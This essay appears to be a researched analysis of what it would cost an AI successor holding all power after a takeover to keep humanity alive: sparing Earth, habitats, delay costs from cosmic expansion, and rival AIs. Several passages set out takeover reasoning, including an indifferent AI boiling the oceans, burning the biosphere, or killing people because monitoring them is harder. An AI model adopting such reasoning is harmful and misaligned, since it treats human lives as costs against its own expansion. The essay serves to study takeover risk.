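# Resource costs of living humans, dormant archives and running emulations

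## The options and how their costs are measured

A civilisation far more capable than humanity could keep humans alive on Earth or in artificial habitats, store them as genomes or brain scans, or run them as computer models of their brains. These options use very different amounts of resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts. A brain scan needs almost no power once it is stored on a medium that holds data without electricity. Running a model of the same brain on present chips would take megawatts.

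Some writers on AI expect machines to end up in control of nearly everything, and a common reassurance is that supporting humanity would then take too few resources for the machines to begrudge. To judge that claim, we need to know how much humanity would use, in which units, and compared with what.

A successor here means an AI system, or a civilisation of such systems, that holds effectively all power and resources after humanity, whatever its aims. A living population consists of biological people who are awake, fed and housed, on Earth or elsewhere. A dormant archive is stored information or preserved tissue from which someone might later restore people, with nobody conscious in the meantime. It could hold brain scans, preserved brains, or genomes, which describe a person's body but not their memories. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings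 at a chosen level of detail. A brain scan is part of the archive until a computer starts running a model built from it, which sharply increases power use.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use a stricter definition of emulation than the everyday one, taken from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. In their account, a simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the inner processes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

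Their example is a large language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If someone asks the model about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the actual memory trace or report that there was none.

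This matters for the accounts because the diary model needs far fewer resources than an emulation. It requires no scan and no connectome (the map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses). A successor that kept eight billion chatbots trained on people's writings would use very few resources, but these would not be emulations, and their low resource use is no evidence of how much eight billion emulations would need.

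The resources an emulation needs also depend on the chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models along seven dimensions: the accuracy of the connectome, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity (how connections change with experience), the detail of each single neuron, the chemical signals that adjust whole circuits, and the resolution in time. They call their minimum standard a minimal brain emulation, but a model that meets it is only a candidate, and how faithfully it predicts the behaviour of the biological brain is measured separately. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and each added detail requires more memory and computing. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, while the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses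 is about one cubic millimetre. Any estimate of the resources a human emulation would need is therefore an extrapolation, better given as a wide range than as a single number.

Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their technical survey, and this comparison of costs leaves them out too. Costs alone do not establish whether a copy is the same person as the original, and that question would remain open however much or little power a perfect emulation used.

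### Units of cost

Watts, or joules of energy per second, measure the power needed to keep something running. Kilograms measure the matter tied up in a habitat, a data store or a planet. Bytes measure the data an archive has to hold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a synapse-level scan of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). Computing speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which can be converted to watts if the chips' efficiency is known.

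Every worked example assumes 8 billion people. At 100 watts each, their bodies use 800 gigawatts. The same figure appears in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Scanning a brain or building a habitat uses energy and materials once, whereas feeding people uses them continuously, so the two can be compared only over a stated period. Suppose, for illustration, that scanning and storing one brain took as much energy as a body uses in a century, about 3 × 10¹¹ joules. After a hundred years, the archive would have saved no energy compared with keeping the person alive. Over a million years, the same energy averages a hundredth of a watt, and the archive's maintenance becomes the main concern. For a successor that plans over very long periods, continuing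 costs will usually outweigh one-off ones.

Stating a cost as a fraction rather than an amount also makes a great difference. The 800 gigawatts are about 4 percent of the energy the world now uses, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The share cost is the fraction of the successor's total resources that is used, and it shrinks as the successor grows. The opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same resources. It need not shrink at the same rate, because 800 gigawatts will run the same machines however much power the successor has. The dispute over whether a tiny share is by itself a reason to spend the resources is about motives and can't be settled by arithmetic.

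Present energy use is also above the physical minimum. Emulating a brain on present hardware takes megawatts, but a human body runs a brain, along with everything else, on 100 watts, so a brain's work must be possible with far less power. Emulations may never get down to 100 watts, though, because a digital computer that tracks every ion channel may always need more power than the tissue it copies. For living people, the body's needs are close to fixed, but growing food, heating homes and moving goods take many times more energy than the body burns, and better technology could reduce that part.

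Delay cost means the resources lost for good because expansion into space starts later or runs slower. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* argues that a successor would not want to wait, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Unlike the cost of food, delay cost need not depend on how many people there are. If a successor spared the whole Earth for the sake of one village, the delay could be as long as if it spared the Earth for 8 billion people.

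### The yardstick budgets

The smallest budget is humanity's current energy supply. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* reports that total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) in 2025, 1.7 percent more than in 2024. Averaged over the year, that is about 19 terawatts, or 2.4 kilowatts for each of 8 billion people. About two-thirds of the energy supplied is lost as waste heat.

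Sunlight is a much bigger budget. The standard astronomical values come from a resolution of the International Astronomical Union, IAU (2015), which puts the intensity of sunlight at Earth's distance at 1,361 watts per square metre and Earth's equatorial radius at 6,378 kilometres. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a flat disc, so the power it intercepts is the area of that disc times the intensity:

π × (6.378 × 10⁶ m)² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W

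BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)* gives 175 petawatts by the same method with slightly different inputs. It adds that clouds and the surface reflect about 31 percent of this, leaving about 120 petawatts for the air, land and sea to absorb.

The Sun emits 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts by IAU values, about 2.2 billion times what Earth receives. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* gives the same ratio, but its percentage for Earth's share is a hundred times too high. The correct figure is about 0.000000045 percent.

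For matter, the figures below rest on the table of masses published by the French ephemeris institute IMCCE.

| Budget | Total | Per person, for 8 billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ W | 2.4 kW | Energy Institute |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 22 MW | IAU |
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ W | IAU |
| Matter of Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ kg | IMCCE |
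| Matter of the eight planets | 2.7 × 10²⁷ kg | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ kg | IMCCE |
| Matter of the Sun | 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg | 2.5 × 10²⁰ kg | IMCCE |

One person's equal part of the Sun's output would be more than a quarter of all the sunlight that now falls on Earth.

The matter budgets need more care than the energy budgets because kilograms of different elements are less interchangeable than watts of sunlight. Earth makes up only about 0.2 percent of the mass of the planets, but Jupiter and Saturn, which hold most of the rest, are mainly hydrogen and helium. Earth accounts for half the mass of the four rocky planets, so a successor that wanted rock and metal close to the Sun would find it the largest single deposit.

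### Dyson swarms

Nearly all of the Sun's light now escapes into space. To use it, a successor would need a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light. The name comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, whose 1960 paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* was about how to look for alien civilisations. He argued that matter and energy ultimately limit the growth of a technical species, and for a solar system like this one he set the limits at the mass of Jupiter and the output of the Sun. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live in.

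Dyson soon explained that he had meant a crowd of separate objects on their own orbits, not the solid shell many readers had imagined, which he called "mechanically impossible". *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) gives practical reasons for preferring a swarm. A solid shell could drift into the Sun, and one bad impact could destroy it, whereas a swarm could lose a few collectors with little effect. A swarm is also useful from the first collector onwards, and its early output can power the manufacture of the rest. Smith calculates that perfectly efficient collectors at Earth's distance could match the world's 2019 energy use with an area of 1.35 × 10¹⁰ square metres, a square about 116 kilometres on a side. By the same calculation, the 800 gigawatts for 8 billion bodies would take a square about 24 kilometres on a side.

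Capturing all of the light is harder, because collectors can shade one another. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) considers two extremes. If the collectors never shade one another, a total area equal to the full sphere around the star captures all the light, though the required manoeuvres may be impossible. If they follow random orbits and only avoid collisions, the captured fraction is 1 − e^(−τ), where τ is the collectors' total area divided by the area of the sphere. Collectors with the same total area as the sphere then capture 63 percent of the light, and capturing 99 percent takes 4.6 times that area. The difference hardly matters for share costs, since 800 gigawatts is two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's full output and three parts in 10¹⁵ of 63 percent of it.

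Construction time matters much more, and estimates of it vary widely. Dyson estimated that dismantling and rearranging Jupiter would take as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years, and that industry growing at 1 percent a year would need about 3,000 years to reach the necessary size. *The Undulator Radiation Collider* (2017), a design for a particle accelerator powered by a Dyson swarm, cites an estimate that a complete swarm could be built in 30 years with less matter than Mercury contains. Much of the difference comes from what is being built. Dyson's layer was a place to live and weighed about two tonnes per square metre. Mercury's whole mass, spread over a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, comes to little more than one kilogram per square metre, which might be enough for thin collectors but nothing else. The rest of the difference comes from the growth rate. Capacity would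 have to double about every eight months to get from the world's present energy use to the Sun's full output in 30 years.

Even on the fast estimate, the successor at first has only a planet's resources, not yet a star's. During that period, the bodies of 8 billion people would use about 4 percent of the available energy, not counting the energy needed to grow their food or heat their houses.

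## Keeping Earth as it is

The simplest way to keep humanity alive would be to leave Earth alone, with its sunlight, climate, oceans and wildlife. A successor that did so would give up a little of the Sun's light and all of the planet's raw materials, and it might have to expand more slowly. Writers who think sparing Earth would take few resources usually cite the lost light, because it is easy to calculate. But for a successor that wants to reach other galaxies, the delay would be a vastly greater loss than the light.

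### Earth's share of sunlight

By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *d* from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Its share of the light is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.378 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The same figure appears in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He treats it as the income a superintelligence would lose by leaving a hole in its swarm for Earth, and compares it to asking a billionaire for $77.

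This share of sunlight is small, but it is about 220,000 times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use. Keeping the whole planet as it is means lighting its oceans, deserts and ice caps as well as its farms.

### Leaving a gap in the swarm

If the collectors orbit between Earth and the Sun, the swarm needs a gap that follows Earth. In a note to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this physically possible but hard to arrange, because objects closer to the Sun orbit faster. A collector at half Earth's distance from the Sun completes an orbit in 129 days and overtakes Earth about every 200 days. The successor can't just leave one place in the swarm empty, because new collectors keep drifting into Earth's sunlight. Each would have to steer around that light or turn edge-on while crossing it, in addition to the manoeuvres that keep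 collectors from shading one another.

The gap also has to be wider than Earth. The Sun is 1.4 million kilometres across, so the light bound for Earth starts out that wide and narrows on the way. At half Earth's distance it is still about 700,000 kilometres wide, and a collector would take about seven hours to cross it. A gap of that size would let through more than five millionths of the Sun's output, about 12,000 times Earth's share. Most of that light would miss Earth, and a second layer of collectors further out could catch it, reducing the successor's loss to about five parts in ten billion. Even without a second layer, placing the collectors only 1 percent closer to the Sun than Earth is would reduce the loss to about four times Earth's share.

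Very light collectors might not have to move out of the path of Earth's sunlight. Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits, and if a reflector is thin enough, the push can balance the Sun's gravity, so the reflector hovers without orbiting. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, studies clouds of such reflectors, known as Dyson bubbles. For the Sun, his formula for the balance point gives about 1.5 grams per square metre, roughly a fiftieth of the weight of office paper. A slightly heavier sheet could circle the Sun in step with Earth. At half Earth's distance, light would have to cancel seven-eighths of the Sun's gravity, which takes a perfect reflector of about 1.7 grams per square metre. A collector that absorbed light would get only half the push, so it would have to weigh half as much. McInnes finds that a static bubble is generally unstable but can stabilise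 itself if the reflectors form a dense cloud around the star. A cloud that circled in step with Earth would need a separate analysis.

Waste heat is a bigger danger to Earth than the shade. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) explains that a swarm must eventually radiate the energy it collects as heat, however it uses that energy. If a nearly complete swarm inside Earth's orbit left a gap for the planet's sunlight but radiated its heat equally in all directions, Earth would receive its normal sunlight plus about the same power in infrared. If Earth absorbed all the infrared and still reflected 31 percent of the sunlight, the temperature at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs would rise by about 60 °C. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this infrared would cook Earth unless the successor aimed it carefully.

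Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* predicts that Earth would freeze once a swarm enclosed the Sun. That would happen only if little of the swarm's waste heat reached Earth. If the swarm left no gap for sunlight and didn't direct its heat toward or away from Earth, Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but all of it as infrared, and plants would die for lack of visible light.

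Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not shade it, but they would send heat back inwards. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a study by the solar-energy researcher Ian Marius Peters found that a complete swarm there would warm Earth by 140 °C. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. This swarm would turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 °C, but it would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about two-fifths of the mass of Mercury.

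pv magazine reports that this swarm would cover only 22 percent of the sphere around the Sun, so most of the light would escape unused. If the successor could protect Earth only by stopping there, sparing the planet would cost it most of the Sun. But the limit comes from the heat that the panels send inwards, and a successor that could direct its waste heat away from Earth would not have to stop at 22 percent.

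It could also close the gap and light Earth with lamps. Even if only a quarter of the collected sunlight came out of the lamps as useful light, matching Earth's present sunlight would take about two parts in a billion of the Sun's output. Leaving out wavelengths that neither plants nor the climate need could reduce that share.

### Matter, oceans and biomass

Earth holds half the mass of the four rocky planets, so its share of useful matter is much larger than its share of light. But a successor could not use most of that matter early on. Lifting all of Earth's mass out of its own gravity takes at least 2.2 × 10³² joules, which is the Sun's entire output for about a week. The sunlight that reaches Earth would take 40 million years to supply that much energy. A successor would therefore need a large swarm before it could take Earth apart, and the material for that swarm would have to come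 from Earth's surface or from elsewhere.

Mercury is an easier source of material than Earth, since dismantling it takes less than a hundredth of the energy. Armstrong, in *The far future of intelligent life*, describes starting with one square kilometre of solar collectors on Mercury's surface. He assumes that half the planet's material is usable, that the collectors are one-third efficient, that only a tenth of the energy spent on lifting material does useful work, and that each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. Each new set of collectors powers the mining for the next. The process needs nothing more from Earth after the first equipment leaves.

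Intergalactic travel does not need much matter either. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch self-copying probes towards the entire reachable universe. They assume a 30-gram payload that builds everything else from local material on arrival. Including the fuel to slow down, each probe weighs between 5 kilograms and 35 tonnes, depending on the engine. If the swarm is already complete and loses only Earth's share of the light, collecting that energy takes about ten microseconds longer.

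So if sparing Earth slows the successor down, it does so mainly at the start, when all its factories and computers are still on the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares stress this stage in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, suggesting that an AI could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn Earth's matter into probes. In a comment under Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also says he thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a much more important threat to humans than a Dyson swarm.

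Waste heat limits how much industry Earth can hold without warming. The planet absorbs about 120 petawatts of sunlight. If machines on the surface released another 1 percent of that as heat, 1.2 petawatts or about 60 times humanity's present energy supply, Earth would warm by about 0.6 °C, and more once feedbacks such as extra water vapour took effect. A successor that wanted to protect the climate could double today's energy use about six times on Earth and would then have to put further growth in space.

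The successor could far exceed the 1.2-petawatt limit for a short time by boiling the oceans. Heating all the seawater to boiling point and turning it into steam would absorb about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. Spread over a year, that is 100,000 times as much heat as the limit allows. The successor could do this only once, but a year of computing and manufacturing on that scale might let it build the first large swarm much sooner.

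Living things offer far less. Soares says, from memory, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if that were true everywhere, including deserts and open sea, the total would be about 1.5 × 10²³ joules. That would power today's world economy for about 250 years, but the Sun emits as much in less than a thousandth of a second. Soares's main point does not depend on the amount, because a successor can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. If it is indifferent to living things, it will burn them whenever they yield more energy than collecting them takes, and any early boost could mean reaching a few more galaxies in time.

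Leaving people free on Earth might also mean guarding against them. Soares argues that a humanity able to build one superintelligence could build a second, and that killing people would be easier than monitoring them all. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce this danger to less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. His estimate seems reasonable for a successor that already controls the solar system, but a weaker one still fighting for control would need a much larger share of its resources to guard against people.

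### What a delay costs

The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its close neighbours together, but everything further out is receding. A probe travelling to a distant galaxy has to cross the present distance plus the space added during the journey. Even light that leaves today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance.

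Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that limit at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it. In today's distances, the limit moves inwards by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the reachable volume lost in a year is about

3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. A slower traveller can reach fewer galaxies to begin with, but the share it loses each year is nearly the same at any speed from 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light.

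At the rounded rate, a one-month delay puts one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe out of reach. That is a quarter of a galaxy on average, or between ten billion and a trillion stars by Ord's estimates. Ord credits Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* with a vivid account of such losses, but argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the proportion is what matters and that it is too small to justify haste.

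Earth's sunlight is trivial to a successor that plans to settle all those galaxies. Ord puts the power of all the starlight in the reachable universe at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and Earth receives about four parts in 10³⁰ of that. The successor would lose as much by delaying settlement for less than a trillionth of a second. If it never meant to leave the solar system, it would lose nothing from this kind of delay and would give up only Earth's light and matter.

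Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping people physically alive would slow a successor's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. This is consistent with Ord's rate, at which a full year's delay loses a fifth of a billionth. But Greenblatt's estimate covers only keeping people alive, possibly in shelters on a ruined planet. He thinks preserving Earth itself would take more, though probably still less than a billionth, which at Ord's rate would allow a delay of up to five years.

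Nobody has worked out in detail how long the delay would be. Christiano guesses "more like a month than a year", or hours or days if AI progress is extremely fast, which he finds implausible. The delay depends heavily on how quickly the successor's industry grows. With exponential growth, sparing Earth sets the industry back by one doubling time if it halves the starting resources, and by ten if it cuts them to a thousandth. If the industry doubles every month, those delays are one month and ten months. If it doubles every eight months, as a 30-year swarm would require, they are eight months and nearly seven years, and the loss from the longer delay would be slightly more than a billionth. Greenblatt's estimates therefore depend on growth being fast or on Earth's resources giving only a modest head start.

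The delay might also overlap with time the successor would have spent waiting anyway. Ord observes that waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. A successor could well spend months testing its first probes, and if it moved its factories off Earth during that time, sparing the planet would not delay it.

All these figures assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord says that observations fit this but don't rule out other possibilities. If the acceleration faded enough, no galaxy would move permanently out of reach, and a delay would lose much less. Rival civilisations would increase the loss, because they could claim galaxies before the successor reached them.

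### Impatience and rivals

So far this section has assumed a patient successor, one that values a galaxy just as highly if it arrives a little later. Greenblatt makes an exception for an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million of the total value from a month's delay. Even a slightly impatient AI would meet that condition. A successor that valued everything 1 percent less for each year of delay would lose about 0.08 percent of the total value in a month, which is 800 times Greenblatt's threshold and 50 million times the loss from cosmic expansion. It would care little about distant galaxies, which take millions of years to reach, and a great deal about having Earth's materials now. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less to gain from taking over and might be more willing to make deals with humans.

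An AI system can lose even more by delaying when it has competitors. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. A head start of a few days can give one system a much larger share of the galaxies, even though it does not increase the total that AI systems get in the long run.

Suppose two equal rivals have industries that double every month, and they divide everything in proportion to their size. If one waits a month to spare Earth, the other becomes twice as large, and the share of the one that waited falls from a half to a third. With weekly doubling, the same delay would leave it with about 5 percent. In a war where the larger side took everything, a lead of a few days could decide the outcome.

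The table shows how much a successor loses under each assumption, compared with what it would have had without the delay.

| Delay | Patient, no rivals | Values things 1% less per year of waiting | One of two equal rivals, doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.003% | 1% |
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.08% | 33% |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% | more than 99.9% |

Soares doubts that AI systems would fight long wars over resources, because he expects one of them to gain a decisive advantage quickly. The winner could then slow down without losing resources to rivals, provided Earth was still habitable when the contest ended. Rivals could also avoid losing resources to one another by agreeing to spare Earth. If each could check that the others were complying, they would all start equally late and keep their shares, and a month's delay would again lose them only one part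 in 60 billion.

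## Keeping people alive in artificial habitats

A successor that wanted Earth's matter could still keep the planet's people alive by moving them into space, or into shelters on what was left of it. This would take far less sunlight than leaving Earth alone, but the successor would have to supply the air, water, food, gravity and radiation protection that Earth now provides.

### Energy

Eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Keeping them alive takes more than that, because each body's 100 watts must come from food, about 2,100 kilocalories a day, and producing food takes more energy than the food contains.

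Crops turn very little light into food. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, works out an energy budget for a settlement of 1,000 people with 50 square metres of crops each. Lamps light the crops at 200 watts per square metre for 16 hours a day, so the lighting for one person averages

50 m² × 200 W/m² × 16/24 ≈ 6,700 W

This yields 121 watts of food (2,500 kilocalories a day), or 1.8 percent of the electricity. *Shielded Dumbbell L5 Settlement* (Janhunen, 2020) assumes 1 percent efficiency and a 30 percent food surplus, which raises the electricity requirement to 16 kilowatts per person.

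A successor with good chemistry could make food without plants. In principle, making sugar from carbon dioxide and water takes only slightly more energy than the sugar contains, so the physical minimum is still close to 121 watts per person. One practical method is to split water with electricity and feed the hydrogen to edible bacteria. If splitting the water kept 70 percent of the energy and the bacteria stored 35 percent of the remainder as food, each person would need about 500 watts, a thirteenth of what the lamps use. These percentages are illustrative, and the food would still have to supply every nutrient.

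Air and water need constant processing. In Turyshev's settlement, which has 100 cubic metres of air per person, carbon dioxide would reach his upper limit about 16 hours after the equipment that removes it stopped working, while oxygen would take nearly five days to fall by a seventh. The International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of the water it collects, and at that rate a person who uses 4 kilograms a day would need 29 kilograms of new water a year. Crops are harder to supply because they evaporate about 225 kilograms of water per person per day, which the settlement has to condense and return to the farm. Turyshev allows 4.1 kilowatts per person for treating and circulating air and water, and about half of that is used to dry the farm's air. Synthesised food would avoid most of this work.

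Even small leaks matter over long periods. Turyshev's settlement loses about 5 kilograms of nitrogen per person per year, mainly through seals and airlocks. At that rate, 8 billion people would lose 4 × 10¹⁶ kilograms over a million years, hundreds of times the mass of the lightest habitats described below. Gas released into space is hard to recover. Janhunen (2020), in *Terraforming the dwarf planet*, explains that sunlight eventually ionises the atoms in rocket exhaust, and the solar wind then carries them out of the solar system.

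People also use energy for heating, travel, computers and manufactured goods. World energy use for all purposes now averages 2.4 kilowatts per person. Liu (2025), in *The cost of O’Neil habitation*, assumes 10 kilowatts per person for a modern lifestyle, which is closer to energy use in the United States. Space habitats also wear out. Turyshev assumes 30 tonnes of equipment per person and replaces about 5 percent of it each year. If the amount of equipment also grows by 1 percent a year, making the new equipment on site takes 7.7 kilowatts per person. With 8 tonnes per person and no growth, the same assumptions give 1.7 kilowatts.

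| Case | What each person gets | Power per person | Total for 8 billion | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body alone | Energy already in the food | 0.1 kW | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Low | Synthesised food (0.5 kW), air and water (1.5), today's average energy use (2.4), replacement of 8 tonnes of equipment (1.7) | 6 kW | 5 × 10¹³ W | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Middle | Crops under lamps (6.7 kW), air and water (4.1), a rich country's energy use (10), replacement and growth of 30 tonnes of equipment (7.7) | 29 kW | 2 × 10¹⁴ W | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
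| High | Parks and farms in natural sunlight, from Janhunen's design for habitats near the dwarf planet Ceres | 156 kW | 1 × 10¹⁵ W | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

The low and middle cases count some energy twice, since today's energy use already includes farming and manufacturing. They also assume the power arrives as electricity. With 30 percent efficient solar cells, the successor would have to collect more than three times that much power as sunlight. In the high case, nearly all of the power is sunlight reflected into the habitats by mirrors.

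Keeping people fed and comfortable takes between 60 and 1,600 times as much power as their bodies use. Once the successor has a Dyson swarm, all of these totals are tiny compared with its output, and even the high case uses less than 1 percent of the sunlight that now reaches Earth. Before then, even the low case would take more than twice the world's present energy supply, and the middle case would take about 12 times that supply.

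Present space technology performs much worse than these designs. Do the Math's *2025* cites a calculation that an hour in space has the same environmental impact as 2,000 hours of an average person's life on Earth. If that ratio also held for energy, each person in space would need nearly 5 megawatts, and eight billion people in space would use about one ten-billionth of the Sun's output.

### Matter

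Published designs vary widely in mass per person, mainly because they provide different amounts of radiation shielding and living space. On Earth, about ten tonnes of air above each square metre of ground stop most cosmic rays. Janhunen's dumbbell settlement, two spheres that circle each other to produce artificial gravity, uses about 9 tonnes of shielding per square metre, mostly asteroid rock. For 200 people, it weighs 446 tonnes per person, of which 432 are shielding.

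Larger habitats need less shielding per person because the shield covers the surface, while the number of people depends on the volume. The shielding per person is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the population. Janhunen calculated that a settlement for a million people would weigh about 35 tonnes per person. Most other resource needs, including food, air and water, grow in direct proportion to the population.

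Including countryside makes a habitat much heavier. The Ceres habitats give each person 2,000 square metres, over half of it rural land with soil deep enough for trees, and weigh about 9,800 tonnes per person. Liu's rough list for one person includes 160 tonnes for a suburban house and garden, 250 tonnes for parkland and 2,000 tonnes for a farm with a vineyard. At the extreme, *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviews a design for an interstellar ship with its own sea, which would carry 250,000 people and weigh 8.8 million tonnes per person, excluding propellant.

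At the other end, a comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* assumes 100 times body weight. For an 80-kilogram person that is 8 tonnes, and for everyone

8 × 10⁹ people × 8,000 kg = 6.4 × 10¹³ kg

The comment uses this figure to argue that the matter would serve better as computers.

| Design | Mass per person | Total for 8 billion | Share of the asteroid belt | Share of Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
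| 100 times body weight | 8 t | 6.4 × 10¹³ kg | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Turyshev, without shielding | 30 t | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ kg | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Janhunen, dumbbell for 200 people | 446 t | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ kg | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Janhunen, Ceres habitats | 9,800 t | 7.8 × 10¹⁶ kg | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ship with a sea, from Hein and colleagues | 8.8 million t | 7 × 10¹⁹ kg | 3% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

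Eight tonnes is less than any of these designs allows, but a successor might get close to it. Half of Turyshev's 30 tonnes is factories, vehicles and tools, which the successor would have anyway. Synthesised food would remove most of the 3 tonnes of farm equipment, leaving about 12 tonnes. Shielding would add no mass if people lived underground or deep inside one of the successor's own structures. Allowing for breakdowns would add mass. If the wastewater plant fails for ten days out of every 35, it has to handle 35 days of water in 25, so it needs at least 1.4 times its normal capacity however large the storage tanks are.

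Shielding also takes less from the successor than its weight suggests, because it can be almost any rock, including the waste left after the successor has extracted the metals it wants. The steel, nitrogen and electronics are harder to spare, but they make up a small part of the mass of the heavier designs.

Heavier designs take much longer to build. Janhunen estimates that elevators from the surface of Ceres could lift 2.8 × 10¹⁵ kilograms a year, once solar panels with an area equal to a fifth of its surface were in place. At that rate, lifting the material for 8 billion people would take 29 years for his own habitats, about 15 months for the 200-person dumbbells and just over a week for 8-tonne habitats. People would have to stay on Earth or in shelters until their new homes were ready. The delay of less than a month that Greenblatt considers probable is therefore realistic for plain shelters,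 but not for orbital habitats with parks.

### The smallest self-sustaining population

If a successor cared more about the survival of the human species than about the people now living, it could keep far fewer humans alive. How many it would need depends on genetics, accidents and how strictly it controlled births.

Biologists work with the effective population size, which is usually much smaller than the number of people. It is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and similar numbers of children per person, that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate as the real one. For an effective population *N*ₑ that starts with unrelated founders, Turyshev gives the average inbreeding after *G* generations as

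*F* = 1 − (1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))^*G*

An effective population of 400 reaches an inbreeding coefficient (*F*) of 4.9 percent after 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The children of first cousins have an *F* of 6.25 percent.

*The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* describes a common rule of thumb that endangered species need an effective population of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. Some biologists would double both numbers. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an estimate, based on 102 species, that the effective size is about a tenth of the smallest viable population. If humans were similar, the long-term rule would require 5,000 people, or 10,000 under the doubled rule.

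Estimates of the minimum number of people needed in a space settlement or crew range from 22 to 44,000, largely because they were made to answer different questions. The lowest comes from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), which simulated a Mars base for 28 years, with supplies arriving from Earth every year and a half. A run counted as successful if the base kept at least ten people or soon recovered to that number. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* reports the result as a minimum of 22 settlers, a figure that is not based on genetics.

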